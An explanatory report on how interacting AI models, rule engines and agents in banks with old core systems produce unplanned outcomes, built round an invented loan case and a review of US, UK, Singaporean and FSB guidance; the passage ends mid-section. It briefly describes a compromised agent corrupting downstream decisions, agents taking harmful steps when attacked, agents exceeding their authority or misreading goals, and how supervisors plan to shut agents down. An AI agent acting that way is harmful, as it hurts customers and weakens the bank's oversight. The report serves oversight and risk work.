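# System-level behaviour of many interacting AI models in banks with old infrastructure

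## What a bank's layered systems are and where the models sit

A large bank runs on layers of software built up over several decades. The oldest layer records who holds how much money. Above it are scheduled jobs, fixed rules, connecting programs and services bought from outside. Banks have since added statistical models and, more recently, AI agents on top. One component's output is often another's input, so a decision about a single customer can depend on many pieces of software that different teams wrote in different years, and the whole system can behave in ways that no team designed.

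Proposals for dealing with this fall roughly into three groups. The first would extend existing model-risk rules to cover interactions between models. The second would remove, in advance, the data, suppliers and methods that many components share. The third would separate the systems from one another or rebuild them. All three rest on claims about how a bank's components fit together.

A model is a method that turns input data into an estimate, such as a credit score or a probability of fraud, though regulators' definitions can be narrower. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the most common type was gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of AI uses. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps through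 other software, with limited human review. A legacy system is older software or hardware that still does essential work and is hard to change or fully document. When one component's output is another's input, the first component is upstream and the second is downstream.

### The layers, from the ledger up

The core ledger is the bottom layer. It records the balance of every account and posts each debit and credit. A mistake there affects customers' money, so banks change the ledger rarely and test each change at length.

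After the business day closes, a scheduled sequence of batch jobs posts the day's transactions to the ledger, calculates interest, charges fees and writes files for other systems to load in the morning. The jobs must run in order because each one reads files written by earlier jobs. Because these jobs run overnight, some inputs to the models higher up are a day old. A model that scores a customer at three in the afternoon may be using the previous night's balance.

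Rule engines apply fixed rules, such as declining a loan if repayments would exceed a certain share of income. In newer systems, analysts can edit these rules in a separate program. Older rules are often in the core's code, where only an engineer who knows that code can find them.

Connecting software, or middleware, carries data between the layers and translates it from one format to another, which can change its meaning. If an income field is empty in one system and the middleware fills it with a zero, an unknown income becomes an income of zero, and every downstream component will use that zero as if it were a real figure.

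The next layer is vendor services, supplied by credit reference agencies, fraud-screening firms, cloud companies and the developers of large AI models. The bank sends a query and gets an answer, usually without access to the method that produced it.

The bank's own models and agents are in the top layer. Models mostly read from the layers below, while agents also write to them, for example when they send a letter, open a case or change a field in a customer's file. Reuters (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. It also reports that the Financial Stability Board, which sets global standards, counts disruption to connected systems among the risks of autonomous AI.

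These upper components rarely work alone. Participants in a generative AI workshop run by the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), an industry group that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, said that most uses involve several interconnected models and components, and that firms or suppliers can update the models independently. This is practitioners' judgement and not a count, but such an arrangement can cause trouble because a change in one model can affect another whose owners changed nothing.

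### Why the old layers stay, and why nobody knows all of them

Part of the reason is deliberate design. In *How a Bank Chief Architect Thinks About AI Agents and Non-Deterministic Systems*, Gupta reports an interview with Lawrence Wan, chief architect of the Bank of Montreal, who separates "systems of record" from the systems that customers and staff use. The bank keeps rebuilding its apps and websites because customers' expectations change quickly, but the accounting underneath needs to change much less. On this view, it is sound engineering to change the core systems more slowly than the apps and websites that sit on top of them.

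Old cores are also hard to replace because a bank must first find out everything they do. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes bank cores that work but that nobody fully understands any more, with business rules buried in the code and little record of where data came from. Mergers make this harder, because the two banks' systems contain overlapping rules and duplicated functions that are difficult to separate. Thoughtworks says European banks spend as much as 70% of their technology budgets on maintaining legacy systems. This is an upper figure from a firm that sells modernisation work, so it is better read as a sign of the burden than as an average.

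Knowledge of the whole system is scattered because responsibility for it is divided. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for their AI. Executives were accountable at 72% of firms, developers and data scientists at 64%, and business users at 57%. Some 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely.

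The gap is widest for bought-in systems. In the fourth survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). These are firms' ratings of themselves, and a firm could know each system deeply without knowing how the systems affect one another.

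Job roles divide knowledge further. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty people who work with AI in finance. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that an explanation for an end user can be as simple as "your balance is too low", but that explanations of earlier steps in the decision have to be more technical because they are for developers and auditors. Another interviewee showed a business team charts of how much each input had contributed to a model's score, but the team could not follow them. Evite and colleagues distinguish four layers at which AI operates in a financial institution: the model itself, the decision-support tool that staff see, the enterprise architecture that connects systems, and the wider setting of laws, markets and people. They note that most research on explaining AI concerns the model. Interactions between components,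 however, belong largely to the enterprise architecture.

### A loan application

In an invented example, a hospital porter whose pay varies with the shifts worked applies for a three-year loan of £8,000. A model reads the scanned payslips, estimates a monthly income of £2,100 and gives a confidence level for that estimate. A credit reference agency returns a credit score. A fraud model produces a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more suspicious.

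The old core system then applies a fixed affordability rule, which allows debt repayments of up to 35% of income. The new loan would cost about £260 a month at a standard rate, and the porter already pays £300 on other debts, so repayments would total about 27% of income and the application passes. A pricing model sets the interest rate from the credit and fraud scores. Throughout, an agent checks the file and writes to the porter when documents are missing or inadequate.

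Ownership might look like this in a typical large bank:

| Component | Who owns it | What the owner can see | What the owner cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads income documents | Data-science team | Payslips, income estimates, confidence figures, accuracy on a test sample | What later components do with a low confidence figure |
| Outside credit score | Credit reference agency | Its own data and formula | The bank's cut-offs and final decision |
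| Fraud score | Financial-crime team | Device data, history of uploads, confirmed frauds | Why an applicant sent more papers |
| Affordability rule | Credit-policy staff set the limit; core engineers maintain the code | The income figure on file, and whether the application passed | How reliable the income figure is |
| Pricing model | Lending product team | Scores received, rates offered, loans taken up | Why a score has moved |
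| Agent that requests papers | Operations team, using a vendor's language model | Messages, replies, time taken to complete a file | What extra papers do to the fraud score |

Suppose the data-science team releases a new version of the document model that reports low confidence whenever pay differs a lot from month to month. This is reasonable, since irregular income is harder to estimate. The agent's instructions are to request more payslips when confidence is low. The porter sends them, but these vary too, so confidence stays low and the agent requests more.

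The fraud team trained its model on past cases in which repeated uploads often meant forged documents, so each new round of uploads adds ten points to the fraud score. An applicant who starts at 35 reaches 65 after three rounds and is declined, because the bank's cutoff is 60. Another applicant, whose file is complete after two rounds, ends at 55 and gets the loan, but at a higher rate because the fraud score feeds the pricing model. Although nobody at the bank decided to do so, it is now turning away or overcharging honest people with irregular pay.

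### Emergent behaviour, bugs and herding

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that is not in any component's specification and arises from how the components interact. The porter's case is an example. The confidence figures are accurate, the agent sends the requests it should, and the fraud model still performs well on cases like those in its training data, so each owner could test their own component and find nothing wrong.

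A dependency graph, which shows components as points and uses arrows to show which component's output feeds another, might not help either. In this case the path from the agent to the fraud score runs through the applicant, who receives a letter and uploads a file, so a map of software connections could easily leave that path out.

A plain bug, by contrast, is a fault in one component, and a test of that component alone can expose it even if the damage spreads downstream. For example, if the document model misses a decimal point and reads £2,100.00 as £210,000, the affordability rule will approve loans that it should stop. If a bad outcome would still occur with every component working exactly as specified, the cause lies in the interaction. Otherwise, the cause is a bug. Many well-known bank outages were caused by bugs in this sense, and the presence of AI elsewhere in the bank does not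 change that.

The check requires a specification, which a legacy system may no longer have. Suppose the document model reports income after tax, but the affordability rule was written when staff typed in income before tax. If a design document for the rule specifies pre-tax income, whoever connected the two made an ordinary mistake. If no such document survives, there is no standard for judging either component, and whether to call the result a bug or emergent behaviour is partly subjective.

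Herding happens among firms, whereas the porter's problem can arise within one bank. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI trading, explains that many trading programs can amplify market swings when they buy or sell at once on similar signals. Lenders could do something similar by all refusing the same borrowers because of the same credit score, even though each bank's own systems might be working correctly. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed slow errors of this type, which spread across firms and may show up only when someone compares one firm with another.

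A common shock is one fault or event that hits many components at once because they share something, such as a vendor. It can occur within a bank, where a vendor's faulty update might reach three models, or across a market, where it might reach thirty banks.

### How much AI banks run

The best count of AI uses per firm is from 2024, when the Bank of England found a median of nine. The median was 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks. Reviewing 39 models separately takes 39 reviews, but finding out which of them are connected means considering 741 possible pairs, even though most pairs in a real bank will have no connection.

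The published figures for 2026 count AI systems, not use cases, so the counts are not exactly comparable. Wraight notes that almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that those ten also held 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the largest potential impact. Interaction between models is therefore mainly a problem for large firms for now.

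| UK survey | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of AI rated highly material | 16% | 7% |

The share in the last row fell because the total number of systems rose faster than the number of highly material ones, so the fall does not mean that banks have withdrawn AI from important work. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that comparisons between the years need some care because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Most of the detailed 2026 findings describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector.

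The share of firms using agents depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Of the firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks this down by autonomy: 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions, and 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. A firm can appear in several groups. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes agents that only advise staff, so the 80% figure overstates how many firms have software acting on other software.

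The porter's agent is nonetheless an ordinary case. It writes to customers, and 16% of the firms already used agents for automated customer communications, a share that rises to 34% when planned deployments are included. No more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within a year. The agent in the example doesn't approve the outcome but influences it through the fraud score, so a firm that classifies agents by the decisions they take could rate it as harmless.

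Worldwide the figures are lower. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI, made up of 23% that were scaling it up or further along and 29% that were still piloting it. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, which have the old cores. Digital Today reports that the fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the figures are nearly a year old. They also cover many small firms: 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI.

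Two other surveys are more directly relevant to banks' internal connections. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems and 30% were using agents in their operations. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) covers a survey of 300 banking leaders in which all but one bank used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 92% said that at least one large language model in their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance. Two of the organisations behind this survey, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI products and have an interest in finding a governance gap. But if the 92% is even roughly right, most banks could not draw a complete dependency graph, because they do not have a full list of the models in use.

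The age of core systems is much harder to establish. Thoughtworks writes of decades but gives no average, and the large surveys offer only indirect evidence. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 46% of AI vendors cited legacy systems and siloed environments as a problem in their work with clients. Traditional institutions relied more than fintechs on their own on-premises computers or a local cloud (39% versus 23%), although software run on a bank's premises isn't necessarily old.

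## The case for extending model-risk rules to interactions

A bank that cannot list its models is unlikely to work out how they affect one another. Model risk management, which large US banks have practised under supervisors' guidance since 2011, covers listing and checking models. Those who would extend it to interactions argue that the expensive parts already exist. Banks have validators who are independent of model builders, committees that can reject a model, and records of each model's purpose. Examiners know how to inspect all of this. Harker (2026) makes a similar case about AI in general in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI.

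The proposal also requires only modest changes. A bank could collect the data for a dependency graph by adding two fields to each entry in its list of models, one for the components that supply the model and one for those that use its output. It could start with the models behind its largest decisions, and it would not need to change the ledger.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on all types of models. This guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

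The American Banker opinion essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme market stress, and few people independently challenged the results. On that account, model-risk management grew out of a failure to see how risks combine, but the routines that followed dealt mostly with one model at a time.

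On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management, with SR 26-2. In the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering. *The Model Has Changed*, by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong for the consultancy Protiviti, compares the old and new guidance. Under SR 11-7, examiners could criticise a bank for not complying, and banks had to review every model annually and document it comprehensively. SR 26-2 drops the annual review and lets the amount of documentation vary with the risk.

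The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Extending SR 26-2 to interactions would therefore give banks more advice, not a binding requirement. SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded that it was a rule, according to the American Banker essay.

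The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) states that sound practice involves assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". It defines aggregate risk as reflecting interactions and dependencies among models, reliance on common assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could harm several models at once. An interaction occurs, for example, when a faulty fraud score leads a pricing model to overcharge customers. Models that never exchange anything can still fail together if they share a bad data feed. A map of which models feed which would help a bank trace the overcharging, but to find the bad feed it would need a record of each model's data sources.

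SR 11-7 contained nearly the same definition, so the idea is about fifteen years old. The consultancy Management Solutions says in its technical note, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, that the 2026 guidance gives aggregate risk more prominence. But the agencies do not explain how to measure it, who should be responsible for it or how much is too much.

Boyadjiev and colleagues point out that the 2011 guidance on ongoing monitoring covered process verification, computer code and system integration, whereas the 2026 guidance mentions only performance and the regular assessment of a model's limitations. System integration is where one component's output enters another. Although the agencies now give interactions more prominence in principle, they give banks less reason to check the places where interactions happen.

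### The routines and how they would change

A bank's model inventory lists the models it uses or is developing. The agencies do not prescribe its contents, but they expect a good inventory to hold enough information to manage risk both for single models and in aggregate. To cover interactions, a bank could usefully add where each model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. In the case of the hospital porter with irregular pay, the document model's entry would then show that the affordability rule uses its income figure and the agent uses its confidence figure.

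Banks next rank their models by materiality, so that the important ones get more scrutiny. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on a model's exposure (how much its output matters to business decisions) and its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements, for example, generally carries more risk than one that does not. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it can do little more than identify it and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material. Small upstream models can easily be classed as immaterial. The document model only reads payslips, so its owners could reasonably describe it as an administrative aid.

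An extended rule could give each component the materiality of the most important decision it feeds, however many steps away that decision is. But in a bank with densely connected systems, nearly every component eventually feeds an important decision, so most would rank in the top group and the ranking would save little work.

Validation tests whether a model performs as expected, generally before its first use. It includes a review of the model's design, assumptions and data, which the agencies call conceptual soundness, and an outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For a chain of components, outcomes analysis would concentrate on the final decision. A validator would check how many of the applicants declined for suspected fraud had forged a document. Because the bank never lends to those applicants, it can't see whether they repay and would have to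 investigate a sample of them by hand.

The agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by objective experts who can also get a model changed. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence, and standing in the organisation. For interactions, standing is probably the hardest to secure. The new document model is an improvement by its own team's measures, and a challenger would have to persuade that team to delay it because of its effect on another team's score. One executive with authority over the whole lending process could decide whether to delay it, but the Bank of England found that most firms divide accountability for AI.

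The agencies describe monitoring after approval as checking that a model still performs as expected when products, clients, markets or the relevance of its data change. They do not mention changes in other models, which can alter a model's inputs just as much. Because sound models can still produce bad results together, an extended rule would require the owner of a component to warn everyone downstream before releasing a new version and give them time to test it.

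### Attempts to map the connections

US regulators have already asked banks to assess how their risk models interact and depend on one another, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Model risk managers grapple with interconnectedness*. Julia Litvinova, head of model validation and analytics at State Street, said her bank was among those that had received feedback from regulators. Some banks used network theory to find out whether more interconnection meant more model risk.

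Network theory offers several ways to measure a component's position in a dependency graph. The simplest is to count the arrows that leave it. Counting all the components that lie downstream of it, directly or indirectly, gives a better guide to how far an error could travel. Analysts can also count how often a component lies on the shortest path between two others. A data-conversion program might produce no estimates and still score highly on this measure because it links many other components.

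Some banks went further and tried using machine learning to assess contagion between models. The year after the Federal Reserve asked certain firms to analyse their aggregate model risk, Risk.net's *Banks warned off machine learning for model risk* reported that US regulators had concerns about this use. Banks acknowledged that they "cannot hide behind a complex tool". Caution is reasonable because a machine-learning estimate of contagion comes from another model that the bank would have to validate, probably with few recorded cases of contagion to validate it against. Counting arrows is cruder, but another person can check the result.

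These reports are evidence that supervisors asked and that banks tried. They are not evidence that the maps prevented any losses.

### Drawing the graph for the loan

Suppose the porter's bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. For each one, it decides whether to ask for more documents and whether to accept or decline. It also sets an interest rate for each of the 800 applicants it accepts, which brings the total to 2,800 decisions.

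Four of the arrows between components are software links. The document model sends an income figure to the affordability rule and a confidence figure to the agent, while the credit score and the fraud score both go to the pricing model. The bank also declines some applicants directly because of a poor credit score or a high fraud score. Two more arrows run from the agent through the applicant, one to the document model, which reads the new papers, and one to the fraud model, which counts the uploads.

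In the table, a decision rests on a component if a different output from that component could have changed the decision. For interest rates, only a change in the rate counts, not a change in whether the bank made an offer.

| Component | Decisions resting on it, software links only | Decisions resting on it, with the path through the applicant | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document model | 2,000 | 2,800 | Yes, unless it is generative AI |
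| Outside credit score | 1,800 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Fraud score | 1,800 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Affordability rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | Probably not |
| Agent that requests papers | 1,000 | 2,800 | No |
| Pricing model | 800 | 800 | Yes |

If the ranking counts only software links, the agent is near the bottom and seems to affect only letters. When the path through the applicant is included, all 2,800 decisions depend on the agent. The document model also ranks higher, because it can then affect interest rates through the agent and the fraud score. A reviewer with these figures would have good reason to ask the fraud team how repeated uploads affect its score, and that question would probably expose the problem. But the reviewer gets these figures only if someone thinks to include the path through the applicant in the diagram.

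The count also doesn't measure how strong an effect is. When the data-science team releases its new document model, the arrows in the graph and the numbers in the table stay the same, but people with irregular pay now go through three rounds of uploads instead of one or none. The graph shows whom to warn about the release, but not whether it will do harm.

To find that out, the bank needs to test the whole chain, either in a small trial with real applicants or in a simulation that makes assumptions about how people respond. Running last month's applications through the old and new versions would show that the agent now sends more letters. It would not show the extra declines, because the stored files contain only the papers that applicants sent at the time, not how they would have responded to the additional letters.

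### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers less than this graph does. The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, provided that no such theory underlies its design or use. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

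The model-risk rules therefore probably don't cover the affordability rule. A bank that had derived the 35% limit from a statistical study of defaults could argue that a theory underlies it, but for many old rules nobody remembers where the number came from. The model-risk rules certainly don't cover the agent, but they still cover the outside credit score, because the agencies apply the same principles to vendors' models.

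Without the rule and the agent, only two of the six arrows remain, and both lead into the pricing model. The document model has none because everything it feeds is out of scope. In a review of aggregate risk that followed the definition strictly, the document model would look like the most isolated model in the bank, even though it set off the porter's trouble. The same problem would arise wherever models exchange information through rule engines, overnight jobs or middleware, as they do in much of an old bank.

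The American Banker essay similarly argues that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, a validator and performance thresholds, but that errors can spread between agents when several work on one process. It cites a finding by Galileo AI that a single compromised agent "poisoned" 87% of downstream decision-making within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, and one vendor's figure is weak evidence about banks in general, but the essay's point about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

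In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies answer that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. This answer is better than it may look because it applies to old rules as well as new agents, and a bank may put both in the same inventory as its models. Boyadjiev and colleagues also stress that the exclusion does not stop banks from using their model-risk teams to help govern generative and agentic AI.

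However, the footnote does not call for banks to consider the excluded components together with the models. A bank could comply by leaving rules to the credit-policy team, agents to operations and models to the model-risk team. Even if each team did its work well, none would be responsible for the connections between these components.

In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would let banks describe how they handle interactions, though it would not create rules. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request mentions agentic AI but is mainly about technology and cyber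 risks.

### What US supervisors have done since

Supervisors have instead been asking about AI during examinations. Sources told Reuters in June 2026 that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). The agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. In practice, examiners seem to be taking the approach Harker recommends, even for technology the model-risk guidance leaves out.

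By October the questions had become more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, says the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC questioned banks of all sizes, both in writing and verbally. The agencies asked what limits banks set on AI agents, how banks monitor and approve the agents' actions, and whether banks can trace and audit the agents' decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system. Other questions covered Chinese-developed models and the use of agents in cyber defence. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

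The porter's bank could answer nearly all of these questions well. Its agent has narrow authority, records every letter and never acts outside its instructions. The reported questions are about controlling an agent, but the problem in the example comes from how the agent's letters affect someone else's model.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it fills much of the gap that SR 26-2 left for the banks the OCC supervises. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), lists seven factors that examiners may use to place an AI use in one of four risk tiers: the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, the impact on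 customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with new prompts or a supplier's updates.

SR 26-2 sorts components by technique, so it excludes simple rules however much depends on them. The OCC's framework improves on this by sorting components by what could go wrong, which matters for old systems. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

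Still, examiners would apply the tiers to one use of AI at a time. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the inventory the OCC has in mind, which links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. That list does not include the components that use the output. A bank could keep separate inventories for models and agents, and record the connection between its document model and its agent in neither. Some of the advice law firms have drawn from the framework goes further. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that banks test for changes in upstream models and assess their exposure to shared providers.

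### The UK, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

The UK's approach covers more of the porter's graph. SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so it could cover a language model that sorts documents. SS1/23 also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model-risk framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The model inventory should help a bank identify how its models depend on one another. A bank could still leave out the 35% affordability rule, which is important but simple.

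In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed risk management guidelines that apply to AI, including generative AI and agents, rather than to models in general. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The guidelines would cover the porter's agent and the document model, but not the affordability rule, which is not AI. The UK and Singaporean approaches would complement each other fairly well in a bank with old infrastructure, where agents and rules are part of the same process.

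The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 draft practices for adopting AI in June 2026. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank, led the work, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. The practices cover governance across the organisation and the stages of developing and deploying AI. They are not binding, but the FSB (2026) strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them.

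The final version followed on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents and now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An inventory entry for an agent can therefore go out of date even if nobody replaces the underlying model.

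If the agent had needed approval from a member of staff before asking the porter for papers a third time, that person might have noticed that the requests were pointless. But the bank would have had to choose this trigger for approval in advance, and a third letter about payslips does not look risky to anyone who is unaware of its effect on the fraud score. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final practices, the FSB wants firms to assess the materiality and risk of each application, both at the start and during use. Like the OCC's tiers, this directs attention to one application at a time.

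Euro-area supervisors have made the recent request that comes closest to asking for a dependency graph. Khaleej Times, citing one person familiar with the supervisors' thinking, reports that they were asking banks to map how they use AI across their businesses and outside providers and to understand the key dependencies. The purpose was to make sure banks could switch systems off and restart them safely, so the maps may not record how one model's output affects another's. Some firms still had significant gaps.

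## The case for removing shared dependence in advance

A map of dependencies helps only if people have time to use it. Supporters of a second approach expect some faults to reach many of a bank's systems before anyone understands what is happening, so they want banks to reduce what those systems share before a fault occurs. For example, a bank could buy language models from several suppliers, withdraw permissions that its agents do not need, or release each update to a few systems at a time.

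The case rests on theory from the study of industrial accidents and from recent mathematical work on groups of AI agents, not on a record of AI failures in banks.

### Accidents that good management may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1999) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. Perrow calls this complex interaction. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps cannot wait, must happen in a fixed order and leave little slack, so damage can spread before operators work out the cause.

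Perrow describes an oil tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The wreck cut a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a seal into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. The oil got through because the spaces were next to each other, not because anyone had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room.

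The hospital porter's loan application has a similar hidden connection, since the agent's letters affect the fraud score only through the porter's replies. But the application is loosely coupled, because letters take days and a clerk could put the file aside for a week without disrupting anything else. Perrow thought that loosely coupled systems often give people a chance to improvise a recovery, although here somebody would first have to notice the problem. An agent that sends instant payments would leave far less time to notice and recover.

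Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, even if they are rare. This makes the theory hard to test, because ten years without an accident do not count against it. Complexity and coupling are also matters of degree, and Perrow stresses that even the most complex systems consist mainly of planned, visible interactions. A bank therefore cannot easily tell whether its systems are complex and tightly coupled enough to be dangerous.

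Adding backups may not prevent shared failures. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that spare components were engineers' main defence against these failures and also the main source of them, because each addition made the design more complex. The same objection applies to a bank that adds a second or third AI supplier for safety.

In a postscript to the 1999 edition, Perrow treated the Y2K problem as the quintessential normal accident of the time. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have misread 2000 as 1900. The problem shows how one old design choice can expose thousands of otherwise unrelated systems on the same day. After years of repair work, the date passed with few serious failures. Nobody can rerun the event without the repairs to find out whether they prevented serious failures or the danger had been exaggerated. Any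 bank that removes a shared dependence in advance will have the same difficulty showing that the money was well spent.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Researchers who study these high-reliability organisations conclude that good design and practice can control technological risk. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, list the habits these researchers found. Staff look for and report small failures, resist simple explanations, and pay close attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from trouble, and let the person with the most expertise take charge in an incident, whatever that person's rank.

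These habits might well have helped the porter if a clerk had reported the third request for payslips as odd and a colleague had looked into it. This would have cost far less than redesigning the lending process.

Banks may not be able to copy these organisations, however. Researchers chose them because they had few accidents, so they are not typical. Min and Borch add that most are public bodies, often with no competitors, so neither rivals nor shareholders press them to trade reliability for profit. Perrow agrees that air traffic control became safer, but explains this partly by changes that made the system less complex and less tightly coupled, which would support redesign as much as good habits.

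Min and Borch studied automated trading through documents, 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. They recommend high-reliability practices for individual firms but found that, under some market conditions, these practices can make the whole market less stable. This could plausibly happen when firms stop trading because prices look wrong. Stopping protects the firm, but during the US "flash crash" of May 2010, many participants withdrew quickly and made the fall worse.

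Teams within a bank can affect one another in a similar way. In the porter's case, the fraud team and the data-science team are each careful, but together they turn away honest applicants. High reliability in every team is therefore not enough. It would help if staff also had the authority to follow a problem from one team to the next.

Perrow's theory does not explain every financial disaster, because a bank with a complicated system can still fail for a simple reason. Min and Borch note that Perrow denied that the 2008 crisis was a true normal accident and blamed wrongdoing by financiers.

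### One fault in many agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) state the argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They ask what risk remains when many agents run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that firms adapt to many tasks. They call a group of agents a fleet. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but their paper is preliminary and presents only their own views.

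The expected harm from a single agent is roughly the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far it reaches. In one simulation, an agent takes 12 steps in a session. If each step has a 0.4% chance of causing financial harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.996¹², or about 5%. When someone attacks the agent, the chance per step rises to 18%, which makes at least one harmful step about 91% likely. The harm also becomes harder to reverse and reaches further. Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated loss is $1,775 because high values of the factors tend to occur together. A bank that estimates each factor separately and then multiplies them would underestimate its expected loss in the same way.

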